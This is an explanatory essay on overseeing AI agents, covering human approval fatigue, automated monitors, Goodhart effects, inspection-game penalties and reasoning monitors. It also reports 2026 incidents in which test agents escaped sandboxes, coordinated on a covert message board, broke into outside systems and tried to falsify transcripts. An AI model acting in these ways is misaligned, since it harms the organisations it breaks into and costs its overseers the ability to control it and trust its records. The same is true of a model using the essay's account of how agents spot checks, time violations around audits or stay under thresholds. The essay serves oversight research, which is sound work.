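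This is a good answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Carrier crews repeat much the same operation thousands of times, and everyone on board wants to avoid a crash. A company that switches to a new AI model every few months has far less time to learn how each model fails, and it can't assume that the model shares its aims.

Leveson, who co-led the 1986 experiment, later developed an account of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats an accident as a failure of control, in which nobody enforced some limit that safety required, whereas many safety models treat it as a chain of failures that passes through a hole in each layer. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and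 shut off the engines in mid-air, even though the sensors and the software both worked as specified.

In STAMP, every controller acts on its own picture of the process below it, and accidents often happen because that picture is wrong. The table below applies this to a company's purchasing agent.

| Controller | What it controls | What it learns in return | How control can fail with nothing broken |
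|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Budget and staff of the security team | Monthly report on savings and incidents | The report omits near misses, so management cuts the number of reviewers |
| Security team | The agent's permissions and the monitor's rules | Alerts and a weekly sample of orders | Nobody tells the team that the agent has a new tool |
| Human approver | Large orders | The agent's request | The request gives the price but not that the contract renews every year |
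| Automated monitor | Orders that break a rule | Log of orders | Two agents order the same goods, and each order is within the rules |
| Purchasing agent | Orders to suppliers | Confirmations | A confirmation arrives late, so the agent orders again |

A second approver who saw the same request would also miss the annual renewal, but adding one line to the request would reveal it. An analyst using STAMP would therefore look at what each controller knows, which counting layers leaves out.

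Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, divide oversight of agents into four levels: single agents, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and whole fleets. They report that 82% of documented agent failures in production involved more than one level. This fits Leveson's view, although they classified the failures using the framework they were proposing. They also use the principle of requisite variety to argue that people can't oversee a fleet of agents without automated help.

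### The person who approves

Automation bias and approval fatigue can weaken human oversight, even though a human approver seems like the ideal independent layer because people don't share a language model's training. Automation bias means trusting a machine's output too much to check it properly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as no longer paying close attention to what one approves.

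Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The approver then sees one harmful request every 50 days on average. At 30 seconds per request, reviewing them all takes 100 minutes a day, or about 83 hours of review for every harmful request received. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.99% of the time and would save nearly all of those hours.

A high approval rate is also weak evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve almost everything if almost everything was harmless. Anthropic first reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that people do look closely when there is something substantial to judge.

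An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks, and in each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the overall rate, the approver in the worked case would let a harmful request through about every 58 days and spend around 600 hours for each one caught.

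Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated check, and the testers had less to lose than they would have on their own projects. They may therefore perform better in real life. Still, the decline over a session fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that developers review each request less closely as the number of requests grows.

Many users avoid some or all permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users grant it more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026)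 warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Approval requests are often part of the reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Even an alert user may be unable to judge a command without that information.

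Sending reviewers fewer requests with better information would probably help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and compares two hypothetical guards, one that asks a person for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The second nominally provides more oversight, but its reviewer is more likely to approve the one malicious action. If a filter forwarded only five of the 200 daily requests in the worked case, the approver could spend 20 minutes on each without working any longer. But the filter would have to include the harmful request among those five.

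### Automated monitors

Automated monitors don't get tired, and they are fast enough to check every action. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and did as well in long sessions as in short ones.

A second layer of oversight may add little. In the same data, the automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers had caught only six of those, so a human review after the check would still have missed 110. The testers usually caught 13.6% of commands, so the ones that the check missed were probably harder for people too. But the larger problem is that the testers caught so few commands of any kind. Even at their usual rate, they would have missed about 100 of the 116.

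Anthropic's monitor is itself a Claude model, which makes shared blind spots more likely. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had done more than the user wanted, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the missed real actions that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The agent had presumably made the same mistake. A model from another company might have caught more of these actions, but the work of Hossain and colleagues is a reason not to expect a large improvement.

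The monitor also shows that an extra layer can increase misses. Its fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real overeager ones. Anthropic then added a slower check, which looks only at what the first has flagged and can overrule it. False alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The multiplication at the start of this section works only if any one layer can stop an action. When two layers must agree to stop an action, a miss by either one lets it through.

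Anthropic had a good reason for accepting this. At 200 actions a day, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% means 17 false alarms, enough to bring back the fatigue the monitor was supposed to relieve, while a rate of 0.4% means less than one. The monitor still hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

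Simpler checks can be more independent. A program that confirms a backup exists shares no training data with a language model, and Ghanem notes that such tools restore independence for the faults they cover. They also avoid one weakness of learned monitors, which can lose their value if developers train agents to satisfy them.

### Supervising agents like employees

In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that controlling agents should not be very difficult, because people already know how to supervise other people. He describes testing Claude Code, which asked him for permission before running risky commands, but he often didn't understand what it was asking to do or why. The requests soon annoyed him, and he gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

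Lee concluded that approving each step is not a very good way to supervise. He prefers the principle of least privilege, which gives workers access only to what their job requires. This is easier with agents than with employees, because a company can run a separate copy of an agent for each task, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment with only the necessary files. People then review the finished work. Software companies already keep old versions of their code, test changes automatically, and may release an update to 1% of users first.

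Lee was answering a 2024 warning from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, they wrote, companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checking or lose to competitors that do. Lee called this a failure of imagination, arguing that an organisation can let agents work quickly inside a sandbox and still keep the important decisions for people. In replies to readers on Understanding AI, he added that institutions learn from their mistakes. Some lawyers got into trouble for filing AI-written briefs without checking them, and he thought the profession had learned to double-check. He conceded that combat is a harder case and expected armies to automate some tactical decisions, with bad consequences.

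Events since then support both sides to some extent. Developers have cut back on checking individual actions, and Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check deliver about 25% more code changes. Teams that adopt new tools early may be more productive anyway, but the figure still gives managers a reason to drop manual approval, which is the pressure Bengio and Hinton described. But checking individual actions seems to have caught very little, and Lee had already recommended relying on other checks. The harder test is whether companies keep reviewing finished work as agents produce more of it.

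Lee's methods have an advantage as layers of oversight because sandboxes, stored versions and gradual releases don't depend on an AI model's judgement, so they don't share its blind spots. The comparison with employees is weakest when many errors have the same cause. Ten clerks rarely make the same mistake on the same morning, so their errors seldom overwhelm the people who check the work, but a thousand copies of one agent may all misread the same unusual invoice within a minute.

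Some of Lee's readers objected that a sandbox works only if the AI isn't capable enough to escape, and that human approval works only if the AI can't talk people into agreeing. Lee replied that his critics overestimate what intelligence can achieve without knowledge, relationships and physical resources. He also thought arguing seldom changes anyone's mind on this point. The agent incidents of 2026, however, offer some evidence about how well sandboxes contain AI agents.

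## What happens when the system adapts to its constraints?

Engineers build a sandbox to hold whether or not the agent inside knows about it. Most monitors are more fragile, because they work best on a system that behaves the same way whether or not it is being measured. A heated room behaves this way because it contains no model of its thermostat, so a thermostat that passed its test on Monday will still work on Tuesday. A capable AI agent may have learned about monitoring from its training data, can often see the rules that apply to it, and may be able to predict what the monitor will flag. These abilities don't invalidate a proof that covers every possible controller, like the one for the car's safety filter. But they can make a measured figure, such as "the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions", out of date, because it describes how agents behaved in the past.

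Behaviour can adapt to a check in at least three ways. Suppose a company judges its purchasing agent by how little it spends. The first way is blind selection, which requires no understanding from the agent. If the company tries 20 versions and keeps the one that spends least, it may keep one that happens to buy paper so thin that it jams the printers. The second is learned pursuit of a proxy, in which training rewards low spending and the agent learns to seek the lowest price regardless of quality. The third is deliberate strategy, which takes more skill. An agent with a different goal, such as favouring one supplier, works out when the monitor checks prices and behaves well at those times.

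The difference matters when the company investigates. An agent shaped by selection or training keeps buying thin paper whether or not anyone is watching, so anyone who inspects the printers will find the problem. But a strategic agent behaves well during any inspection it expects.

### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it:

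- **Regressional:** Whoever picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. No inexact measure avoids this problem.
- **Extremal:** Selection pushes the system into a range where the old relationship fails, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for.
- **Causal:** Someone changes the measure without changing what it stands for, like a teacher who raises the marks of pupils who have learned nothing.
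- **Adversarial:** Someone with other goals exploits the measure. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed them.

Suppose a developer tests many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest safety score. The versions' true safety averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and each score includes random error with the same standard deviation. One version in 1,000 happens to trigger a flaw in the test, so it always scores 150 although its true safety is 20.

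| Versions tested | Average score of the winner | Average true safety of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 73 | 60 |
| 100 | 92 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 20 |

Testing more versions helps up to about 100. By 1,000, the score is still rising, but the winner is less safe than a version picked at random. Without the flaw, the winner's true safety would have kept rising, to about 77 points with 10,000 versions.

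El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of further optimisation depends on how common very large errors are. It is useless under the weak form of the law and harmful under the strong form. Rare, large errors can therefore matter more to a monitor's designer than average accuracy. They are also hard to find. In the example, a check on 300 versions would miss the flaw about three times in four.

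No version in the example was trying to fool anyone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not account for adversarial effects because models were then too weak for such strategies, but it warned that this could change. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concluded that capable models exploit proxies as a structural consequence of optimising them, and that the usual fixes to training may not be enough. That is a broad conclusion to draw from text versions of small grid puzzles, but it agrees with the arithmetic above.

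### Exploiting a proxy during use

A model can also start to exploit a proxy during use, with no change to its parameters, if its outputs are repeatedly fed back to it. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment from another 2024 paper, whose first author is also called Pan. In that experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets also became more toxic.

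In one experiment, one copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays while another judged each draft and suggested improvements. After five rounds, the judge rated the essays much higher than human readers did, and the human ratings fell in the last round. A third copy, which saw each draft without the earlier ones, gave ratings close to the human ones. When the editor and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings shrank and was no longer statistically significant. So a monitor may well judge better if it does not share the agent's whole conversation.

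Pan and colleagues found a smaller effect with GPT-4 and suggested that stronger models might be less susceptible, but later results are less encouraging. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write programs and revise them over several rounds, showing the model one failed test each time. They swapped the expected answers of two tests in each problem, so that a correct program would fail both. All six models lost accuracy over the rounds, including two of the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had kept improving when the tests were correct.

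Few of these errors look like cheating. For most models, the most common error was to conclude from a wrong test that they had misunderstood the task, and then solve a different one. So an agent that trusts a faulty sensor can go wrong even if it is trying to help.

Reinforcement learning on ordinary feedback raised the number of such errors in Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 229 to 855. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong tests to the training data, the number fell to 85. The model trained this way did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, apparently because it rejected feedback too often. Someone who relies on containment alone can't retrain the model and would have to correct the tests instead.

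Agents that act in the world may have more chances to exploit a proxy than a program on a test bench. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent's actions change what it observes next, so a small flaw in its instructions can recur.

### How large must a penalty be?

Game theorists study deliberate strategy with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to stop someone from breaking a rule. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses them for train tickets and arms control. Suppose a violation gains an agent 10 if nobody detects it, and the inspector detects 5% of violations. An agent that is caught gains nothing and pays a penalty P. On average, a violation is then worth:

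0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × P

Obeying the rule is worth 0, so the penalty deters the agent only if P is more than 9.5 ÷ 0.05 = 190. In general, if the chance of detection is q, the penalty must exceed the gain times (1 − q) ÷ q.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 40 |
| 5% | 190 |
| 1% | 990 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 |

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves a similar result for insurance. As the chance of detection approaches zero, the necessary penalty grows without limit, so the insurer has to improve its checks or accept the risk.

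Deterrence depends on how likely the agent thinks detection is on a particular occasion. Avenhaus notes that regular fare dodgers in Munich often recognised ticket inspectors before being checked. Suppose a monitor checks 5% of an agent's actions and catches every violation it checks, but the agent recognises nine checks out of ten and behaves well during those. The monitor then checks only about one in 190 of the agent's other actions. The penalty now has to exceed 1,900, even though the company checks as often as before. An agent that knows a fixed threshold can avoid the penalty by staying just under it, as the scripted "threshold dancers" do in Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation.

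Agents can also adapt by counting audits. Suppose a company can run only one audit in two days. If the agent sees the audit on Monday, it can safely break the rule on Tuesday, and if the company always waits until Tuesday, the agent can safely break it on Monday. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for the best random schedule. If the penalty equals the gain, the company should audit on Monday with probability one third. The paper also shows that if the company commits to such a schedule in advance, the agent will obey as long as an audit remains. After that, nothing deters it, so the company would do better to hide completed audits from the agent.

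Commitment also solves a problem with large penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor who weighs the cost of each audit against the reward for catching a violation. Suppose an audit costs 1 and a catch is worth 5. Auditing is then worthwhile only while more than one action in five is a violation. If a harsher penalty makes violations rarer than that, the auditor does fewer audits and violations become more common again. At the balance point, doubling the penalty halves the number of audits and leaves the violation rate at one in five. In this model the agent keeps its gain even when caught, so the threshold in the earlier example would be 200 instead of 190.

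### What a penalty assumes about goals

A penalty of 190 deters an agent only if its goals give that loss some weight. Fines and prison work on people because most people want money and freedom. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not value either by default, so it is unclear how such penalties could deter them. For example, an agent that cares only about finishing today's task has no reason to avoid a budget cut tomorrow.

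Deterrence therefore depends on the agent's goals. The agent must care for long enough about something the overseer can take away, even if its goals don't match what people want. Bostrom's tokens had the same limitation, since somebody first had to make the AI want them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a good case that the threat of losing resources should deter an AI agent even if nobody knows its goal, because almost any goal requires resources such as money and computing power. The paper proposes that AI agents act through a new kind of company, an "A-corp", which could forfeit its property for a breach of contract or other legal wrong. This would probably work best on agents with long-term, open-ended plans, which are also the ones people have most reason to worry about.

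Losing its assets would not deter an agent whose violation achieves everything it wants, because it would have no further use for them. The penalty also can't exceed what the A-corp owns. If an A-corp has assets of 100, confiscating all of them deters a violation that gains 10 only if the chance of detection is above 9%. Researchers have begun to test sanctions on AI agents in simulated markets, where the agents' responses are easier to measure.

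Penalties in training, by contrast, can work even if the model does not care about its score. Agarwal and colleagues say that training gives a model an "incentive" to do something when it makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards. However, such training is part of alignment.

### Keeping the sensor out of training

An agent can save its violations for unmonitored moments only if it can tell when someone is watching. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's 2026 safety framework lists it, along with awareness of monitors, among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. A model that recognises a test may still behave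 well for good reasons, but the result is then weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so a monitor can check more than an agent's behaviour by searching this text for signs of a harmful plan. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning it was a less reliable guide to what the model was doing.

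To keep a model's written reasoning useful for monitoring, developers can hide it from the graders, the people or programs that score the model during training. If graders marked down reasoning that mentioned a harmful plan, the model could earn a better score either by no longer making such plans or by no longer writing them down.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test runs contain a violation, and that a monitor reading the model's reasoning catches 80 of them. After the developer trains the model against this monitor, the monitor flags only 8. There may now be only 10 violations, with the monitor still catching 80% of them, or there may still be 100, with the monitor missing 92. The developer can't tell which from the monitor alone, so a monitor is no longer a good measure of violations once the model is trained against it.

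*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a model trained on an evaluator's verdicts on its answers. The model's accuracy improved at first. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make the evaluator approve wrong answers. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. That is easy to do for problems with known answers, but often no one has a correct answer for whether an agent's plan is harmful.

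Agarwal and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They train the auditor together with the model it checks and keep adjusting the rewards of both, so the model never faces a fixed monitor. In programming tasks, this reduced false answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. The experiment used a small model and problems whose solutions a computer can check, so it is weak evidence about monitoring a capable agent's plans.

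Hiding the reasoning from graders also prevents developers from training on some of their best evidence of bad intentions. And it only partly protects the monitor, because developers who discard a version after the monitor flags its reasoning are selecting for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag, even if no grader ever saw it. In the table of safety scores above, choosing among ten versions does little harm, while choosing among thousands does a great deal. Occasionally discarding a version is therefore probably much safer than training on the monitor's verdicts.

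### Limits that do not depend on the agent's beliefs

Hard limits on access avoid most of these problems. An agent without access to the payroll database can't change anyone's salary, whether or not it can detect the monitor, penalties deter it, or it can tell a test from real use. The limit gives the agent no score to exploit and doesn't require the company to catch it.

Limits also reduce the penalty needed to deter a violation. If a spending cap reduces the gain from a violation from 10 to 2, a penalty with a 5% chance of detection has to exceed only 38 instead of 190. But a strategic agent can use everything the limit allows, so a company that caps spending at $2,000 a day should be able to survive losing that much every day until somebody notices. Like a safety filter, the limit also has to cover every route to the harm, and most jobs require some access that an agent could misuse.

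Many observed failures involve no strategy. Claude was merely overeager in the real actions that Anthropic used to test its monitor, and the coding models that followed wrong tests were trying to solve the problem. An agent that oversteps because it misjudged its permissions has no reason to hide this. It will probably make the same mistake in a test as in ordinary use, and its log will show what it did. Ordinary monitoring works well for such failures, and past catch rates should remain roughly valid until the model or its task changes.

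These cases are good evidence that overreach is common but much weaker evidence that deliberate strategy is rare, because an agent that successfully hid its violations would not appear among the observed failures.

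## What did the incidents of 2026 show about detecting and stopping AI agents?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations during tests. Neither company had intended this. The companies' logs recorded most of what the agents did, but the companies took between nine days and about 16 weeks to discover the break-ins.

Three intervals, each starting at the first break-in, show how well the feedback loop worked in each case. Detection time ends when somebody notices the break-in, attribution time when somebody works out whose agents were responsible, and disclosure time when the developer tells the affected organisation.

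| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First break-in | 11 July | 18 June | April |
| First noticed by | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI, 11 or 12 August | Anthropic, 24 July |
| Detection time | About 2 days | About 8 weeks | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Attribution time | 9 days | About 8 weeks | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Disclosure time | 9 days | 12 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks |

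In the second and third cases, the developer detected the agents by searching its own logs, so it knew at once whose they were. Hugging Face noticed its intruders quickly but did not know whose agents they were. It could defend its own servers, but it did not know whom to ask to switch the agents off.

### Alarms that did not lead to a stop

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software, in an environment it had meant to keep off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI testing nonprofit METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack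 on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. According to Dubach's summary of the company's technical timeline, published on a personal website, Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and began replacing its credentials. Because the attack had taken place over a weekend, it also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. But the attack may already have been weakening when Hugging Face responded. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and they do not know why.

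Friction hindered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but they refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

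- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** A second alarm followed after heavy agent traffic had knocked out a shared internal service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline and repaired it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.
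- **8 July:** Agents were on the internet again.

The sensors therefore picked up the problem at least twice before the attack, and the weak part of the loop was the controller. On 27 June, the people in charge saw the deviation and decided not to correct it. On 5 July, they corrected the service but let the same kind of evaluation start again. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

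The next alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure and solved one of the test tasks three minutes before the shutdown began. On 20 July, OpenAI compared its findings with Hugging Face's and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. It announced this the next day.

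### Break-ins that nobody noticed at the time

The developers discovered the other incidents only by going back through old records. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. When a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent broke into the site. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. It had read aggregate statistics and internal file names, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

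OpenAI discovered the break-in about eight weeks later, during a review it had started after the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the weeks since August "validating and investigating the facts".

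The warning then took more time to reach the people who needed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on e-mails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The government has since set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and the responsible minister has asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site.

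Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that it examined 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in total. The test machines, run by an outside partner, had internet access by mistake, though the model had been told they had none. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

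The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation. It had published a harmful software package, which a public registry automatically removed after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it.
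- **An internal research model** concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Only the registry's automatic check and the research model's own judgement cut any of this activity short; Anthropic's own monitoring did not. The check was a feedback loop outside Anthropic, and the model's judgement is closer to alignment than to containment. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases, although they are consistent with newer models responding better.

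### Missing limits and thin monitoring

The limits outside the model failed in different ways at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic believed that it had a barrier between the model and the internet, but there was none. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had a barrier, but its agents got through it. OpenAI also had a problem with common-cause failure, because many agents depended on the same internal service and one weakness in it worked for all of them.

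Better isolation would not have prevented every incident. The agent that broke into the Medicare site was doing research on the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. When a task requires the internet, a company can't rely on isolation and has to monitor what the agent does there.

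Anthropic had been monitoring some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If six runs are bad, a company that reads a random 1% of all its runs has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Reading 10% raises the chance to 47%, and a 95% chance requires reading about 39%.

Checking every run is much more promising, because a long attack gives a monitor many chances to catch it. If a monitor catches only half of all dangerous actions and its errors are independent, it will miss every step of a ten-step attack only about once in 1,000 attacks. The agents in the Hugging Face attack took thousands of actions over several days. Even a mediocre monitor would probably have flagged some of them if it had been running, though someone would still have had to respond to stop the attack.

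Monitoring depends on an accurate record. The OpenAI agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for evidence of cheating, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI also says the models were very open about these attempts in their written reasoning. That was fortunate, but a company should probably also keep a record that its agents can't write to.

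One of the easiest improvements is to stop giving agents impossible tasks. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it.

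### What tests of single agents miss

Testing agents one at a time can show a company what each does alone, but a group of agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues report that over 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents took part in experiments that might have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

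Sharing also makes rare discoveries much more important. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular weakness. A developer who tests 20 agents separately will probably conclude that the agents can't find it. But among 1,200 agents there is about a 70% chance that at least one will, and if they can communicate, all of them then know about it.

A monitor that judges each agent separately has a similar weakness, because a request for help may look harmless in one agent's log but alarming beside 1,000 similar requests. To detect the pattern, a company would have to measure something about the whole group, such as the number of messages between agents that should not be in contact. The set-point would have been unusually easy to define in this evaluation, because the correct number was zero. It would be much harder to define for a company whose agents are supposed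 to work together.

Outsiders were limited in what they could establish about the group. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and allowed the company to redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, in which researchers could run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour.

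### How far the incidents apply to ordinary use

The agents in all three cases ran without some of the safeguards that customers' agents have. Developers remove safeguards in cybersecurity tests to measure what a model can do. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how often agents break into systems in ordinary use, and six runs out of 141,006 is not an estimate of that rate.

In preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after the attack, models were less than a hundredth as likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested. Anthropic says that its standard safeguards would have blocked what its models did. These claims are plausible, but both companies had an interest in making them, and they tested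 the safeguards against attacks that they already knew about.

The incidents also deserve to be taken seriously as evidence about ordinary work. The Medicare agent had an everyday research question, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. Companies use many agents internally before release, sometimes with weaker safeguards, and an outside organisation suffers the same harm whether an agent comes from a test or a product.

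On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by 31 August it was describing a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems: a tendency to interpret evidence in a convenient way and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a similar view among researchers, who say that better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

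### Pauses and restarts as slower loops

The companies' responses were also feedback loops, and most were much slower than the agents.

| Response | Speed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's new classifier blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person | Before the action runs |
| OpenAI's new rule for serious alarms | About an hour if staff meet both 30-minute targets |
| OpenAI begins stopping the evaluations on 19 July | 5.5 hours after the alarm |
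| OpenAI shuts down the last copy it found of the model family involved | 10 days after the alarm |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |

OpenAI's new rule gives the monitoring system 30 minutes to notify staff of a serious problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is now the default, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI was still developing a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the alarm.

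On 11 July, the agents shared internal information from Hugging Face with one another 26 minutes after first obtaining it. They needed about 11 more hours to be able to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. A one-hour loop would therefore have been too slow to stop the sharing but fast enough to prevent most of the damage. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this, and the alarm of 27 June shows that an alert does not guarantee a response.

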